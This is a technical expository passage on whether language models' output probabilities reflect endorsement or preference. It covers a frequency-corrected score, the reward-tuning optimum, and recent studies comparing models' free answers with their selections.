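Rodriguez and colleagues worked out how the two sets of probabilities would be related in an ideal agent. The agent is unsure which answers are valid, so it spreads its belief over every possible list of valid answers. To answer a question, it draws one of these lists in proportion to its belief and picks an answer from it. When asked for a wrong answer, it draws a list in the same way and picks something not on it.

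For an answer y, let V(y) be the agent's probability that y is valid, G(y) the probability of giving y when asked for a valid answer, and W(y) the probability of giving y when asked for a wrong one. Then

G(y) = V(y) × g(y),

W(y) = (1 − V(y)) × w(y),

where g(y) is the average probability of picking y from the lists that include it, and w(y) is the average probability of picking y as a wrong answer when the list leaves it out. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives their theorem:

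V(y)/(1 − V(y)) = (G(y)/W(y)) × (w(y)/g(y)).

The left side is the validator's odds that the answer is valid. If the agent is equally ready to name an element as a right answer and as a wrong one, w(y) equals g(y), and the odds are G(y)/W(y). The table applies this to an agent with invented beliefs about noble gases.

| Answer | V: chance that it is valid | g and w: readiness to name it | G: given as a right answer | W: given as a wrong answer | G/W |
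|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 49 |
| Oganesson | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0002 | 49 |
| Nitrogen | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The agent is nearly certain that oganesson is a noble gas and doubts that nitrogen is, but it answers "nitrogen" three times as often as "oganesson". The ratio G/W removes the effect of familiarity and recovers the odds of 49 to one for both helium and oganesson.

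The logarithm of this ratio, log G(y) − log W(y), is the frequency-corrected score. With a real model, a researcher can estimate G from an ordinary prompt and W from a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer. A simpler version, similar to the PMI score of Holtzman and colleagues, replaces W with the probability of the answer when the prompt contains no question. If that probability is proportional to g(y), dividing G by it gives a constant multiple of V(y), which ranks the answers in the same order as V(y).

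The derivation assumes that every answer is either valid or invalid and that the agent never gives an answer it believes is invalid. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't have such coherent beliefs, and that developers rarely train them to give wrong answers on request. They also can't check whether w(y)/g(y) is close to one. It may not be, because a model asked for a wrong answer might favour answers that are nearly right. If w were 0.60 for nitrogen instead of 0.30, G/W would be 0.056, half the true odds.

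A further limitation, more important for a study of preference, is that the correction is better at showing which answers a model endorses than which of those it prefers. "Which French city should I visit?" has many valid answers, and V may be close to one for both Lyon and Nice. A preference for Lyon would then appear in g, along with Lyon's familiarity, and the correction is meant to remove g. If the preference affected g but not w, it would survive in the corrected score, but w/g would no longer be one and the score would no longer measure validity.

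### Does the correction work?

Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on three tasks: following detailed writing instructions, completing Python functions, and naming members of a category such as furniture. For each prompt, they scored a fixed set of correct and incorrect responses. AUROC is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one. The correlation is between the generator's score and the logarithm of the validator's odds. They used Gemma 4 (31B) for Python and Gemma 2 (9B) for the other tasks, both without extra training.

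| Task | Measure | Raw log-probability | Corrected by probability without a question | Corrected by wrong-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | AUROC | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.645 |
| Writing instructions | Correlation | 0.163 | 0.440 | 0.253 |
| Python | AUROC | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.711 |
| Python | Correlation | 0.341 | 0.224 | 0.385 |
| Categories | AUROC | 0.669 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
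| Categories | Correlation | 0.315 | 0.500 | 0.480 |

Both corrections always made it easier to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The one that needs less computation lowered the correlation on Python, although Rodriguez and colleagues write that both raised it on every task. On the writing task, raw probability was barely better than chance at picking out the correct response, which is strong evidence against reading it as endorsement on that task.

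They then trained models to rank responses by corrected score in the same order as the validator. For Gemma 4 on Python, the correlation reached 0.763, compared with 0.490 for the best earlier method. On categories, the new method did no better than *RankAlign*'s training method. They did not test whether this training improved a model's most likely answer. A higher correlation after training also doesn't show that the two scores reflected the same underlying view beforehand.

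### What reward training adds to the base model

A similar correction applies to chatbots that developers have tuned with rewards. Tuning starts from a reference model, often called the base model, and raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. The usual objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Write p0(y) for the base model's probability of y, p(y) for the tuned model's, and R(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

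(sum of p(y) × R(y)) − β × (sum of p(y) × log(p(y)/p0(y))),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tuned model from the base model. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

To find the best p, define

q(y) = p0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

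β log Z − β × (sum of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the divergence of p from q, so the objective is highest when p equals q. The optimal tuned probability is therefore proportional to the base probability times exp(R(y)/β). Rearranging,

R(y) = β × log(p(y)/p0(y)) + β log Z.

Since β log Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the change in an answer's probability from the base model determines its reward up to a constant, but its raw probability alone does not. The base probabilities and rewards in the table are invented, and β is 1.

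| City | Base probability | Reward | Tuned probability | Tuned divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Lyon | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Nice | 0.15 | 1 | 0.28 | 1.90 |
| Lille | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 3.13 |

Lille has the highest reward but is the least likely recommendation. Paris is the most likely, although no city has a lower reward. Reducing the penalty gives the reward more weight. With β at 0.25, Lille would have a probability of 0.69.

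The formula is Luce's rule with the weight split into two factors, much as Dagsvik's model separates how common an option is from how attractive it is. Because the base probabilities sum to one, Z is finite whenever the rewards have an upper limit, even if infinitely many wordings of a recommendation have the same reward.

Economists know this form from the theory of rational inattention, which describes people for whom learning about their options takes effort. When this effort lowers their utility in proportion to the expected reduction in entropy, the probability of choosing an option in a given situation is proportional to its average probability of being chosen across all situations, times exp(utility/λ). Here λ is the utility lost per unit of information. The average probability works like a habit, or prior, that people adjust using information about the situation. Unlike the base model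 in reward training, which is fixed in advance, this prior is part of the solution and can change with the menu.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible result, and training may stop well short of it. A neural network also can't adjust each answer independently, so rewarding one recommendation of Nice may raise the probability of similar sentences that received no reward. Training scores only the answers the model samples, and the probability of any other answer changes through generalisation.

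Some developers drop the penalty or replace it with a limit on the size of each update. Without a penalty, the optimum gives all the probability to the answers with the highest reward, and the change from the base model no longer measures how much better one answer is than another. Developers may also train in several stages with different rewards, in which case comparing the final model with the original base model mixes the effects of all the stages. Outsiders often can't make the comparison because the reference model isn't public.

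Even a perfect estimate would recover only the reward used in training, which comes from human raters, another model or an automatic check. A successfully trained model behaves as if it valued that reward, which is a reasonable sense of "prefers" for some purposes. But the change from the base model leaves out any preferences the base model had already learned. People who wrote about Paris often recommended it because they liked it, so a high base probability for Paris may reflect their liking as well as the city's familiarity.

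### Do models endorse what they generate?

Experiments that ask one model both to produce answers and to judge them can show how closely its answers match its judgments. *RankAlign* measured the correlation between the log-odds of an answer's first token and the log-odds of "yes" against "no" when the prompt asked whether the answer was right. The table gives the results for two small models before any extra training. The last two datasets in the table contained only correct answers.

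| Task | Gemma-2-2B, all answers | Gemma-2-2B, correct answers | Llama-3.2-3B, all answers | Llama-3.2-3B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.764 | 0.548 | 0.785 | 0.557 |
| Finding a synonym | 0.584 | 0.328 | 0.538 | 0.270 |
| Completing a passage | – | 0.061 | – | 0.093 |
| Trivia | – | 0.194 | – | 0.130 |

The correlations for all answers are higher partly because both methods help separate right answers from wrong ones. Among correct answers, which are closer to a choice between several good cities, probability and endorsement are much less correlated. But these correlations may also be low because they compare answers to different questions. If one question has a single good answer and another has seven, a model can endorse all eight, but it has to divide its probability on the second question among seven answers.

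The 2025 researchers also checked how often a model endorsed the answer it had just generated. Gemma endorsed 80.9% of its trivia answers and 41.5% of its synonyms, while Llama endorsed 3.3% and 16.3%. Llama's trivia figure is hard to explain, since it had accepted every correct trivia answer in the test set. The yes-or-no format evidently affects a model's responses, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging free answers.

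### Listing cities and then comparing them

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied questions of taste, which have no correct answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities and removed one duplicate. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, then chose between pairs of these names. Each name appeared in two pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders with 50 different wordings of the question, for about 20,000 comparisons per model.

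Names from early in the list won 44% of their comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% for Gemini 3 Flash, 49% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48% for GPT-5 Mini. None of these figures differs significantly from 50%, whereas early names should have won most of their comparisons if the models preferred the names they produced first. Blumer and colleagues write at one point that earlier names did better, but in their results those names did slightly worse.

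The theme of a name mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the list in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. It later favoured names from mythology, ancient history and the video game *The Sims 4*, which were in the last third of the list. It tended to reject names based on medieval trades or chess, which came earlier.

A name's position in a list only roughly indicates its probability, because "Summerwind" is likely to follow "Springdale" whatever its appeal. Asking for one name at a time, thousands of times, would be a better test. The comparisons were biased too. GPT-5 Mini picked the first city shown only 39% of the time, while in a separate test with baby names, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first one 82% of the time. When asked which name it would "put first", the model usually chose the one that came first in the alphabet.

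In an older set of comparisons covering every pair, Blumer and colleagues took a majority vote across the 50 wordings, and about 91% of the results for cities were consistent with a single ranking. The model thus had a fairly stable order of preference among the names, but the order in which it had listed them predicted this preference poorly.

### Choosing a reply and writing one

The preference in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is the user's, and the paper tests whether models apply it only when it suits the situation. One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In one situation the user can afford anything, and in the other only coffee from the self-serve urn. The researchers had GPT-5.5 generate such pairs and kept the 1,227 that passed their checks. They tested eight models, which either picked one of four replies or wrote their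 own.

Claude Opus 5 chose the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the ordinary coffee in the second. When it wrote its own replies, it again recommended hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second it told the user to skip the urn and find another café later.

| Model | Both selections right | Both written replies right | Written replies followed the preference in both situations, after two right selections |
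|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 71.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 90.1% |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because another language model graded the written replies and Lu and colleagues left out replies that hedged. The last column is better evidence because it covers only pairs where the same model selected correctly both times. In most of those pairs, the model's written replies still followed the preference when they shouldn't have.

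Listing the options probably helped, because a list that includes ordinary coffee makes setting aside the user's preference an explicit choice. Lu and colleagues also tested five of the models with the preference removed from the prompt. These models still selected the reply that matched it 30% to 40% of the time in situations that suited it, and only 2% to 3% of the time in the others. The replies and the situation therefore partly revealed the correct answer.

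Giving a model options doesn't always help, though. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave models planning problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint, and an exact program determined the right decision. On the same 1,080 problems, selecting from four responses instead of writing one raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 94.7% to 97.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 95.6% to 96.8%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 90.6% to 83.4%.

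The instructions for written answers also had a large effect. In a larger set of problems, Li and colleagues found that spelling out what a response must contain raised Claude's accuracy from 85.7% to 90.6%. The share of its responses that were correct in every detail rose from 32.2% to 87.1%, partly because the original instructions hadn't fully specified the format the checking program required. The results of comparing written answers with selected ones therefore depend partly on the instructions used.

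### Does a mismatch refute preference?

These mismatches may arise because producing an answer and selecting one are different tasks. A person who is asked for a good film may name the first one that comes to mind, then choose another when a friend offers the two titles side by side. The planning problems support this explanation, because they have correct answers and the models still did better at one task than the other. A mismatch on a question of taste could have the same cause.

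But if this defence always worked, no result could count against the claim that a model has a preference. Maurice's defence of his travel choices has the same problem. If a preference holds only for one prompt in one format, saying that the model has it just describes the model's answers to that prompt.

A mismatch can also arise because the model has no firm preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract and in concrete dilemmas. The two rankings generally agreed better when the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and the correlations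 fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice can thus produce a ranking even when the model has little or no preference.

The evidence refutes the strong claim that the log-probability of a free answer is a utility that also determines the model's judgements and selections. It is too weak to show that models have no preferences, and Blumer and colleagues' results suggest that selections, taken alone, can be fairly consistent. It is still unclear whether probability helps predict which of several acceptable answers a model will select, because none of these studies measured the probabilities of a model's free answers to a question of taste and compared them with the same model's later choices between those answers.

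The tuned city model shows how such a study could separate familiarity from reward. Its free probabilities are 0.35 for Paris and 0.16 for Lille. If the same probabilities determine its choices when it is offered only these two cities, it should pick Paris about 69% of the time. If its choices depend only on the reward, at the same β, it should pick Lille about 82% of the time. The researcher would need to offer the cities in both orders and with several wordings, so that the result isn't decided by a habit of picking the first option or by a word like "first" in the question.
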